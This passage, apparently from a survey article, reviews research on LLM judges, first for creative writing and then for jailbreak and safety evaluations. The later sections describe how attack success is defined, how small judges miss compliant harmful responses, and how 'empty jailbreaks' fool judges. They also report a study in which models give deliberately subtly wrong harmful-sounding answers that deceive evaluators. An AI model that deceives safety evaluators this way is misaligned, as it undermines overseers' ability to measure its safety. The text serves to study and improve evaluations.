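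The abstract compares the 0.87 with 0.38 for the best human non-experts, but the 0.38 is for ratings of novelty. On quality, the non-experts' ratings correlated with place of publication at −0.33, which means they tended to prefer the forum poems to those in *Poetry*. The like-for-like gap is therefore larger than the one in the abstract. The non-experts and the editors differed sharply on the same poems, and the LLM judges' ratings were in line with the editors' choices.

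The ranking format probably helped. When the models instead placed poems one at a time into the three groups, Claude was right for 60% of them and GPT-4o for 52%. Guessing would give 33%.

Place of publication is an indirect measure of quality. It reflects the taste of a few editors and possibly the poet's reputation, and it doesn't show which of two poems in the same magazine is better. The groups also differed widely. With 15 points for first place and 1 for last, Claude gave poems from *Poetry* an average of 11.7, those from smaller magazines 9.1 and forum poems 3.3. Most of the correlation therefore comes from separating poems that an editor had accepted from beginners' work that nobody had praised. That is useful for a first pass through submissions, but it is much easier than choosing between two publishable poems.

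The judges may also have recognised some of the poems. All 90 were at least nine years old when the researchers tested the models, so they could easily have been in the training data. The prompt made the problem worse by requiring a list of authors and titles, which suggests that the judges saw the poets' names. A judge could then guess the magazine from a well-known name without assessing the poem. The study is modelled on the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method of rating creativity that requires creators to be anonymous.

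Claude's scores may reflect a general impression of each poem, or familiarity with it, more than separate qualities. The researchers also had Claude rank the poems by how innovative they were and by how similar they were to other poems it had read. These rankings are meant to be opposites, but the *Poetry* group averaged about 11 points on both, and the forum group about 4. Unless the researchers reversed the similarity scale before averaging, Claude ranked the *Poetry* group as both more innovative and more similar to other poems. Repeating the test with new, anonymous poems would show how much of the 0.87 depends on Claude recognising the poems.

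### Professional writers and ordinary readers

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison with professionals. It used 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote from the same plots. Three experts assessed each story on 14 yes-or-no questions about its creativity. Sawicki and colleagues report that language models were worse than the experts at evaluating the stories. Those models are long outdated, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

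More recently, Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 and four other 2025 models to find the expressions that professional writers had called novel. The models did about equally well. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.41, roughly four times the score of random picks. The models were much worse at finding expressions that did not fit their context, where GPT-5 scored 0.14.

These scores look less poor next to the writers' agreement with one another. The paper reports a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but it uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, so 0.78 means that two writers gave the same verdict on 89% of expressions. The writers called only about 7% of expressions novel, and two writers choosing at random at that rate would agree on 87%. Ordinary kappa would therefore be only about 0.15. The researchers chose the other version to avoid kappa's known weakness with rare labels. Even so,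 a model could hardly score well against writers who so seldom called the same expressions novel.

A judge's novelty ratings can still be informative in aggregate. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count novel expressions in pairs of passages that imitated famous authors. Professional writers, who had already chosen the passage they preferred in each pair, were more likely to have chosen the one with more novel expressions for its length (odds ratio 1.88, where 1 means no relationship). The link was weaker among members of the public, who rated a separate set of pairs (odds ratio 1.24). The public was less likely to choose passages in which GPT-5 found more ill-fitting expressions, but those expressions made no measurable difference to the professionals' choices.

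However, every pair that the professionals compared had one passage by a human writer and one by a model, and in the same study, human passages contained more expressions that writers considered creative. GPT-5's count may therefore have predicted the professionals' choices partly by indicating which passage a person had written. Pairs with two human passages would be a better test.

Several studies find that experts and lay readers value different things in stories. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories, using 17 measurable textual features. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed and how emotion changed over the story. Only one type of reader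 judged each collection, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, avoided this problem by showing both groups the same passages. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with 20 sample excerpts. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay readers tended to prefer the AI one, so no judge could have agreed closely with both groups.

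The experts' preference also changed with the generator. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the same experts preferred the AI passages 62% of the time. A judge that had learned to always favour human writing would have matched the experts on 83% of the first comparisons but only 38% of the second.

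## Whether judges prefer conventional writing

Critics often accuse LLM judges of rewarding conventional writing. This accusation combines the claims that judges prefer AI-written text, that they prefer predictable text, and that they impose one taste where readers differ. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a judge might favour AI-written stories only because they contain fewer typing errors, and a judge that always chose the strangest story would impose one taste without preferring predictable text.

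### AI-written stories and translations

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who wrote them, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model and the study's only LLM judge, rated the same stories, with a separate prompt for each quality. The table gives average scores for six of the eleven qualities.

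| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the two sets about equally. They scored the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. Llama scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story full marks on six. Its average gap between the two sets was 0.40 points, compared with 0.14 for the readers.

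The judge therefore seems to have exaggerated a slight preference that the readers may have shared. Its gap on overall creativity was no larger than theirs, and was statistically significant only because Llama's scores hardly varied. Llama also gave nearly everything a 5, which left no room to score the AI stories higher, so its preference for them could be stronger than these gaps suggest.

Llama was also poor at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation with readers was 0.01 on surprise, 0.23 on overall creativity and 0.31 on elaboration, the highest of the eleven. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, while readers' creativity scores correlated with novelty, originality and surprise. Llama's correlation with readers is weak partly because each story had only about two human ratings, and an average of two opinions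 is hard for any judge to predict.

The readers' near-equal scores for human and AI stories also call for some caution. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read that version was reading a model's prose. The two sets also answered different writing prompts, and only the AI stories had to be 200 to 500 words long.

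The result is better described as a preference for AI-written text, or for something common in it, such as clean grammar. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. The study used only one judge, so it cannot show whether newer models have the same preference.

*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026), a study of literary translation, found a related problem in a newer judge, GPT-5.2. The study used extracts from poems, short stories and thrillers in English and Russian. Professional translators and GPT-4o each translated the extracts into Dutch or Catalan, and professionals also corrected GPT-4o's versions. The professionals and GPT-5.2 then marked errors in all the translations. The table adds up the error counts for individual texts.

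| Errors marked by | Human translation | Corrected GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 104 | 110 | 109 |

The paper describes this as a bias in favour of machine translation. Compared with the professionals, GPT-5.2 was too harsh on human translations and too lenient on GPT-4o's. But it marked almost the same number of errors in both, which looks more like a failure to tell good translations from bad ones. Only 28% of the errors it marked matched one the professionals had marked.

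The individual errors are better evidence of a preference for conventional writing, because GPT-5.2 sometimes treated sensible departures from the original wording as mistakes. It marked as errors 15 of the 38 solutions that the professionals had praised. One was a Dutch version of "inwardly assenting" that means "tacitly had to agree", which is more natural in Dutch than a literal translation. GPT-5.2 also faulted Catalan translators for converting "thirteen feet and two inches" into metres, but accepted a machine translation that kept the feet and inches.

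The study used only six source texts, none longer than 182 words. The professionals who marked the errors had also translated the texts, so they may have been lenient with their own work. Leniency could explain part of the difference in error counts, but it is less likely to explain why GPT-5.2 rejected a conversion to metres.

### Perplexity and self-preference

Researchers usually measure how predictable a text is by its perplexity. A language model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is:

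perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model used to measure it, but not necessarily to other models.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, trace the claim about predictable text to earlier work on self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that judges prefer their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation. They found that judges scored low-perplexity (more predictable) text higher than people did, whoever had written it. A model's own output is usually predictable to that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

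The stories in the Tutone study only partly fit this explanation. Across all 200 stories, Llama's scores on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose, so it tended to rate the more predictable stories as more original. But within the AI stories, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction. The overall pattern may therefore be due in large part to the difference between the human and AI sets.

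Predictable writing can also be better. Readers in the same study gave slightly lower scores to high-perplexity stories, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness. Spelling mistakes and abrupt changes of subject make a text hard to predict, and a judge that marks them down isn't showing a bias.

### What training changes in a judge

The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to make its writing more uniform. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether this training also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, a developer using such a judge would have trouble noticing that a generator's writing had become dull.

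They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Both families have public versions from successive stages of training:

- **Base:** the raw model, which has only learned to continue text.
- **SFT (supervised fine-tuning):** the model has learned to imitate example answers.
- **DPO (direct preference optimisation):** the model has learned from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

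OLMo-2's fourth and final training stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr's training starts from the Mistral-7B base model and ends with DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, which produced 1,389 usable stories in all.

As writers, the models did become more predictable. The base model of the other family found the trained versions' stories less surprising per token than the base versions' stories, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. (Surprise here is the logarithm of perplexity.)

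Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers asked which story was better and recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then estimated how much that probability depended on predictability, holding length constant. The second column of the table shows this effect in percentage points for an average pair. A positive number means the judge leaned towards the more predictable story.

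| Judge | Lean towards predictable story, in points | Prefers intact to scrambled story: "better" | Prefers intact to scrambled story: "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 2.3 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 1.9 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 2.6 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 2.8 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −0.8 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −0.8 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −2.5 | 98% | 40% |

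Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable writing. OLMo-2's preference grew by about half a point from the base to the final version, while Zephyr's shrank. These estimates are uncertain because the study used only ten prompts. The researchers calculate that the true growth could be as much as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differ most, so OLMo-2's small preference could have roughly doubled without the study detecting it.

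The last two columns come from a check of whether the judges could do the task. A model that cannot judge stories still produces probabilities, which might look like a preference. The researchers therefore paired 60 stories with copies that had the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time.

Every version passed when asked which story was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained versions failed. Most of the failing judges tended to answer "A" regardless of which story was in that position. Zephyr SFT chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and did so with confidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The standard definition of creativity includes both novelty and value, so that reading leaves out value.

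The wording seems to have caused the failure. Putting the question in each model's usual chat format made little difference for the two SFT judges, while replacing "more creative" with "better" fixed the problem. A mistake in the code made the new wording "The more better response is", but both SFT judges passed again when the researchers repeated the check with correct grammar.

A judge's creativity scores for real stories can still be meaningful even if it fails on scrambled text. Zephyr SFT sensibly preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its own prompt and stopped mid-sentence. In another pair, it chose a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153". The scrambled-text check is best used as a warning, and a developer can run it on any judge in an afternoon.

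Training also strengthened some known biases. When asked about creativity, both model families became more likely to choose the longer story, and the final versions were less consistent than the base models when the stories swapped places. No version could reliably recognise a story that answered the wrong prompt.

### Why predictability is hard to isolate

The experiment tests only whether training adds a preference for predictable writing, not whether judges have one at all. OLMo-2's base model already tended to prefer predictable writing. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the results do not contradict the 2024 findings on self-preference. Larger judges may behave differently.

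A more serious problem is that each pair contained stories from two different training stages. Stories from later stages were more predictable, so a judge that seems to prefer predictable stories may instead prefer some other feature of later-stage writing. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, some of the estimates changed sign. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether the judges prefer predictable or unpredictable stories, and report only that they did not detect the growth they were looking for.

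A cleaner test would use pairs of equally good stories by the same model that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final version in three ways:

- **Asking for an improbable story.** The results were no less predictable than ordinary ones. The model tended to reach for melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.
- **Raising the temperature**, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words. This made the stories much less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that the next line says "hasn't existed for centuries".
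- **Choosing the most and least predictable of several ordinary stories.** The difference was smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories that the researchers checked had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. They didn't give these pairs to an LLM judge, because a judge that agreed with them might just be choosing the more coherent story. The same problem affects any study that treats high perplexity as a sign of originality. Human-written stories with separate ratings for quality would make a better test.

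### Where readers disagree

Judges can also miss differences in taste. The main evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They took 15 responses to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to tell whether people really disagree or one rater is unusual.

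The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from four LLM judges, including GPT-4o, and six reward models. Both kinds of model correlated less with the human ratings when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The researchers suggest that this happens because developers mostly train such models on examples with clearer differences and more agreement.

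Part of the drop would occur even if the judges were equally accurate everywhere, because narrowing the range of quality lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.75. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is:

1 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80

Among responses of similar quality, the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.5. The judge makes errors of the same size as before, but the correlation falls:

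0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.55

Disagreement among readers can have a similar effect. If half give a response 5 and half give it 1, its average is 3, so the most divisive responses tend to have averages near the middle. Those averages are also less certain. With 25 ratings, the standard error is 0.4 when readers are split evenly between 1 and 5, but 0.1 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest group of contested responses contained only 15 of the 750 responses, or 2%.

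The drop in correlation is therefore weak evidence that judges have particular trouble when raters disagree. A better test would compare one half of the 25 raters with the other half on the same responses. If the halves predicted each other much better than a judge predicted either, the judge would be missing something that readers share. Whatever its cause, a low correlation is still a reason to distrust a judge's ranking of similar responses.

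*Artificial Hivemind* also argues that different models give strikingly similar answers, but this claim is now in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original responses and collected new ones. *Artificial Hivemind* had reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In that study's shared responses, which came from 43 models, Schaeffer's team found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%, along with many rarer comparisons.

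They also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. But even when two answers to the same request express different ideas, they typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even against this stricter baseline.

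The third objection is to the paper's recommendation that developers change how they train models, since rewording a request also made the answers more varied by several measures. None of the three objections concerns the human ratings or the judges' scores, so the reanalysis neither weakens nor confirms the finding about judges.

### From a split vote to a training signal

A judge can consistently pick the same story even when readers are almost evenly split. Suppose 25 readers compare a plainly told story with one told in fragments, and 13 prefer the plain one. That vote shows almost no overall preference, since 25 coin tosses would split 13 to 12, one way or the other, 31% of the time.

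Now suppose a judge always prefers the plain version, and the 25 readers split 13 to 12 in favor of it on each of 100 such pairs. The plain stories win 52% of the readers' votes and 100% of the judge's verdicts. If the benchmark records only which story the majority preferred, the judge's accuracy is 100%, even though it disagrees with 12 of the 25 readers on every pair.

The distortion grows if a developer trains a model on the verdicts. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the type Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes, the gap between two stories' scores determines the predicted chance that one beats the other. If the training data contains all the readers' votes, the best-fitting gap is ln(13/12), or 0.08. If the data contains only the judge's verdicts, a larger gap always fits better, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops or something else limits them.

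The generator learns from those scores. In one standard method, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score / β), where β controls how far the generator may move from its starting point. The table assumes that β is 1, that the generator originally wrote plain and fragmented stories equally often, and that training on the judge's verdicts stopped at a gap of 3.

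| | Trained on readers' votes | Trained on judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for plain stories | 52% | 100% |
| Score gap | 0.08 | 3 |
| Plain stories after training | 52% | 95% |

The generator keeps writing both kinds of story if the developer uses the readers' votes, but it almost stops writing the kind that 12 of 25 readers preferred if the developer uses the judge's verdicts. A human panel would cause the same problem if the developer kept only the majority choice, so the loss comes partly from discarding the split in votes and partly from the judge's taste. Recording the share of votes, or allowing the judge to declare a tie, would preserve more of the disagreement.

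This is an idealised calculation. Jiang and colleagues warn that current reward models favour one response over others that people like equally well. Tutone and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models increasingly write for other models. Both warnings rest on comparisons of ratings, and neither team trained a generator on a judge's scores to measure the effect.

Evidence also suggests that preference scores are not the main cause of uniform writing. In the study of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, nearly all of the drop in surprise, as measured by the other family's base model, came during the SFT stage, when the models imitated example answers and had not yet learned from preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite work showing that human preference data favours familiar text. Replacing LLM judges with people would therefore not necessarily make generated writing less conventional.

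### Rubrics and personal judges

A developer might try to correct a judge's taste by describing good writing in more detail. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. Their data included upvotes, prizes and publishing decisions in seven fields. They compared models trained on the texts and outcomes with models that used only automatic checks and criteria an LLM could apply.

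In coding, maths, journalism and law, the checks and criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full models could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61 to 85%. Putting more weight on written criteria also made the models capture less of the preference that the criteria missed. A detailed rubric may therefore make a judge of fiction more consistent without making it agree much more with readers.

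Another option is to train a judge to predict a particular reader's verdicts. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the 48 stories from *Art or Artifice?* and the three experts' answers to five of its questions, 720 verdicts in all. GPT-5 received the expert's number and one example of that expert's verdicts, and its answers correlated with the experts' at 0.24. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for the task reached 0.61.

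The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5. The Qwen model's main advantage was an extra score, defined as the change in its judgment after it is given the expert's explanation. It is unclear from the paper whether the model still had that explanation during testing. If it did, the explanation could have revealed the verdict. A Qwen model of the same size, trained to predict verdicts and explanations without this score, had a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.43 for the model with the score.

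A convincing test would use new stories and withhold the explanations. It would also need several readers who disagree consistently, because a personal judge is useful only if a reader's past verdicts help predict the next one.

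## What a safety judge counts as a successful attack

In a typical safety test, researchers send a model many harmful requests, some of them disguised, for example as fiction or as questions about history. An LLM judge then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers often call a successful attempt a jailbreak, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. Success can mean several things, and the same responses can produce very different rates depending on which meaning the judge applies.

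### Four definitions of success

- **No refusal:** the attack succeeds unless the model declines the request.
- **Willingness:** it succeeds if the model tries to do what the user asked, however badly.
- **Usable harm:** it succeeds if the response contains something that would help a person do harm.
- **Policy breach:** it succeeds if the response breaks a particular set of rules, such as a company's usage policy.

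Suppose a museum hides a token for a treasure hunt and forbids its chatbot to discuss where the token might be. The token is in the fountain, and a visitor asks where to look. The token's location stands in for harmful information, and the table shows whether each of four possible responses counts as a successful attack.

| Chatbot's response | No refusal | Willingness | Usable harm | Policy breach |
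|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | No | No | No |
| A short history of treasure hunts | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Of course! Look under the stone lion." (wrong) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I can't reveal that it's in the fountain." | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The wrong answer about the lion is a successful attack under every definition except usable harm. The attack success rate over the four responses is 50% for no refusal and policy breach, and 25% for the other two. Two definitions can give the same rate but count different responses, as both pairs do here. The last column also depends on the museum's rules. If they only forbade revealing the true hiding place, the wrong answer would not break them.

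Published tests use all of these definitions, sometimes in combination. The data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page label each response as either a jailbreak or a refusal and omit unclear verdicts, so they have no category for the history of treasure hunts. A judging prompt in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) includes OpenAI's usage policy, but also an instruction that models should avoid both affirmative responses and helpful information. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) counts a response as harmful if it meets any one of several criteria, including encouraging harm, giving clear steps, and answering in a roundabout way without explicitly refusing. A judge applying these criteria could label the history of treasure hunts harmful, although it doesn't encourage harm or reveal harmful information.

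Scores reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original HarmBench disguises its requests with 16 attack methods and uses its own classifier to judge the responses. The HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests undisguised and uses a different classifier.

### Judges that miss compliance

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, measured how much the result depends on the judge when everything else stays the same. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine published kinds of disguise, and two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, each answered all 900 prompts. Eight judges labelled each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Evasion meant responding with, for example, fiction, general education or disclaimers, without giving harmful detail. The table shows the percentage of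 responses that each judge labelled as compliance and the percentage it did not label as refusal.

| Judge | Qwen: compliant | Gemma: compliant | Qwen: not refused | Gemma: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 52.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 54.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 | 52.0 | 28.4 |
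| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 | 58.9 | 35.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 34.3 |

On Qwen's responses, the highest compliance rate was 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate was only 1.6 times the lowest. On Gemma's responses, the highest compliance rate was 22 times the lowest, even after excluding Llama 3.1 8B's rate of zero.

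The three smallest judges mostly labelled compliant responses as evasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference judge, labelled 152 of Qwen's responses compliant. Gemma 2 9B called 137 of these evasive and 14 compliant. This error is dangerous because it makes an unsafe model look safe.

An agreement rate can hide a judge's failure to recognise compliance. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma's 900 responses compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them. The reference judge labelled 72% of the responses refusals, so a judge that labelled every response a refusal would have done nearly as well.

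Bin Safi argues that small judges react to the style of a response. The rubric associates evasion with fiction and educational overviews, and several of the attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. The reference judge found 26 compliant responses from Qwen to requests disguised as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged none of them compliant, while gpt-oss-20b judged all 26 compliant. The small judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them more vulnerable, but the study did not test this by changing the prompt.

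The problem seems to affect larger models too. Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper does not count among the failing judges, labeled only 2 of those 26 responses compliant.

The study had no set of correct labels, and the reference judge may be too lenient. Human annotators labelled samples of the responses under slightly different guidelines. Their labels imply compliance rates of 27% for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, compared with 17% and 15% for the reference judge on the same samples. The samples were small, so the human figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

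The check that Bin Safi proposes is to publish how often each judge used each label. Llama 3.1 8B's counts for Gemma were 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliance, which should prompt someone to read the evasions. When several judges have labelled the same responses, a simple rule can flag a suspicious count:

1. Exclude any judge whose agreement with the reference judge is no better than it would get by always giving the reference's most common label.
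2. For each label, find the remaining judge that used it second most often. Continue only if that label is common enough, at about 10% of responses.
3. Flag any judge that used the label no more than a third as often.

For compliance on Qwen's responses, the second-highest count was 204, so the threshold was 68. The rule flagged Qwen3 8B, with a count of 64, but not Llama 3.3 70B, with 110. The rule needs no human labels, but it works only if at least two of the judges can recognise compliance. It also cannot detect a judge that applies a label the right number of times but to the wrong responses.

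Non-refusal rates varied less across judges, but they depend on how the rubric treats borderline cases, such as a model explaining how to protect card data when a user asks how to steal it. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the non-refusal rate for Qwen's responses rose by 9 points when Bin Safi ruled that such answers were evasions rather than refusals. That ruling and two other corrections raised the rate from 42% to 59%, while the compliance rate stayed at 22%.

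### Responses that sound harmful but are useless

A response can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) called such cases "empty jailbreaks" in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They compared evaluation methods on the same requests and responses and, according to Bin Safi's summary, found that coarse methods overstated attack success when the responses were empty. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, assesses usefulness as well as refusal. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) similarly reported that many apparent jailbreaks contained invented content.

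*Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges notice when the harmful content is missing. The researchers wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, then replaced more and more of the facts while keeping the malicious tone of the opening and ending. Four models judged the results with five published judging prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge still flagged as jailbreaks once no real facts remained.

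| Judging prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi et al. (2023), first prompt | 95 | 83 | 92 | 65 |
| Qi et al. (2023), second prompt | 91 | 45 | 94 | 47 |
| Zhang et al. (2024) | 90 | 82 | 95 | 100 |
| Liu et al. (2023) | 60 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| Chao et al. (2024) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

In 15 of the 20 combinations, the judge flagged more than half of the useless answers. The prompt mattered too, since Qwen2.5 32B flagged none of them with one prompt and at least 92% with the others.

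Yan and colleagues conclude that judges rely on toxic language. Their experiment shows that most judges' verdicts depended little on the facts, but the role of tone is partly inferred, because the researchers never tested answers that kept the facts without the malicious tone. They also count every flagged answer as a false positive, which is correct only if the judge is meant to detect usable harm. Under the willingness definition, an eager answer with useless instructions is a successful attack.

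Lack of knowledge probably explains some of these errors, as it does in medicine and finance. When the same four models classified statements about drugs, weapons and fraud as true or false, they were right only about 62 to 67% of the time.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues report that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate errors that make them harmless. These answers fooled every judge the researchers tested that relied on the response text.

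According to Papernotes' summary of the study, the researchers tested the judges by telling models to write fake answers, so the result does not show how often models do this unprompted. The fakes from more capable models were more likely to pass as real jailbreaks. They even fooled StrongREJECT (running on GPT-5-mini), which is designed to separate useful answers from useless ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, seemed to do better than the other judges only because it also missed many real jailbreaks.

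The researchers had more success with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. According to Papernotes, probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of responses to ordinary requests. Testers need access to the generator's internal activity to use a probe, and outside testers of commercial models usually don't have it.

Fake answers raise the attack success rate, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but the small judges in Bin Safi's study made models look safer. A test could contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

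### Does the judge follow the policy it is given?

A developer might try to solve these problems by writing the intended definition into the judge's prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that judges often keep applying the standard they learned in training. They gave 13 judges a safety policy and had them classify text as safe or unsafe. Most of the text was users' requests rather than models' responses, but the paper reports similar results for both.

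Removing the policy from the prompt hardly changed the judges' accuracy. This doesn't prove that the judges weren't using it, because the policy was similar to the ones AI companies use in training. The researchers therefore tried two policies that differed more from those. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for neutral information.

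On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new policies, but on average they changed about 5%.

Two further tests suggest that the judges understood the new rules. In one, the policy classed only ball sports as unsafe, and most judges applied it perfectly, but Claude models and Tiny Aya, a Cohere model, misjudged 15 to 45% of items that were dangerous by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport.

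In the other test, the researchers removed every mention of safety and replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". The judges then changed their verdicts in response to the new policies more than twice as often, but still less often than they should have. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual grading, where judges often failed to follow a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned in training.

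This resistance is sometimes useful. Few developers would want a judge that accepts any mention of self-harm as safe because a prompt says so, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety-specific judges may resist such changes by design. They also warn that a more adaptable judge is easier to mislead. But some legitimate policies differ from the usual one. A news organisation's writing tool may need to describe violence, and a request about alcohol may be acceptable in one country but not another.

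A judge that agrees closely with human labels may still fail to follow a new policy, since the study found no consistent relationship between the two. Developers can test whether a judge follows their policy by writing requests that should get a different verdict under it than under the usual policy. The study changed only which topics counted as unsafe. An instruction about whether an attack succeeds when the model is willing to help, or only when its answer could be used to cause harm, would need a separate test.

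### Intent or usable harm?

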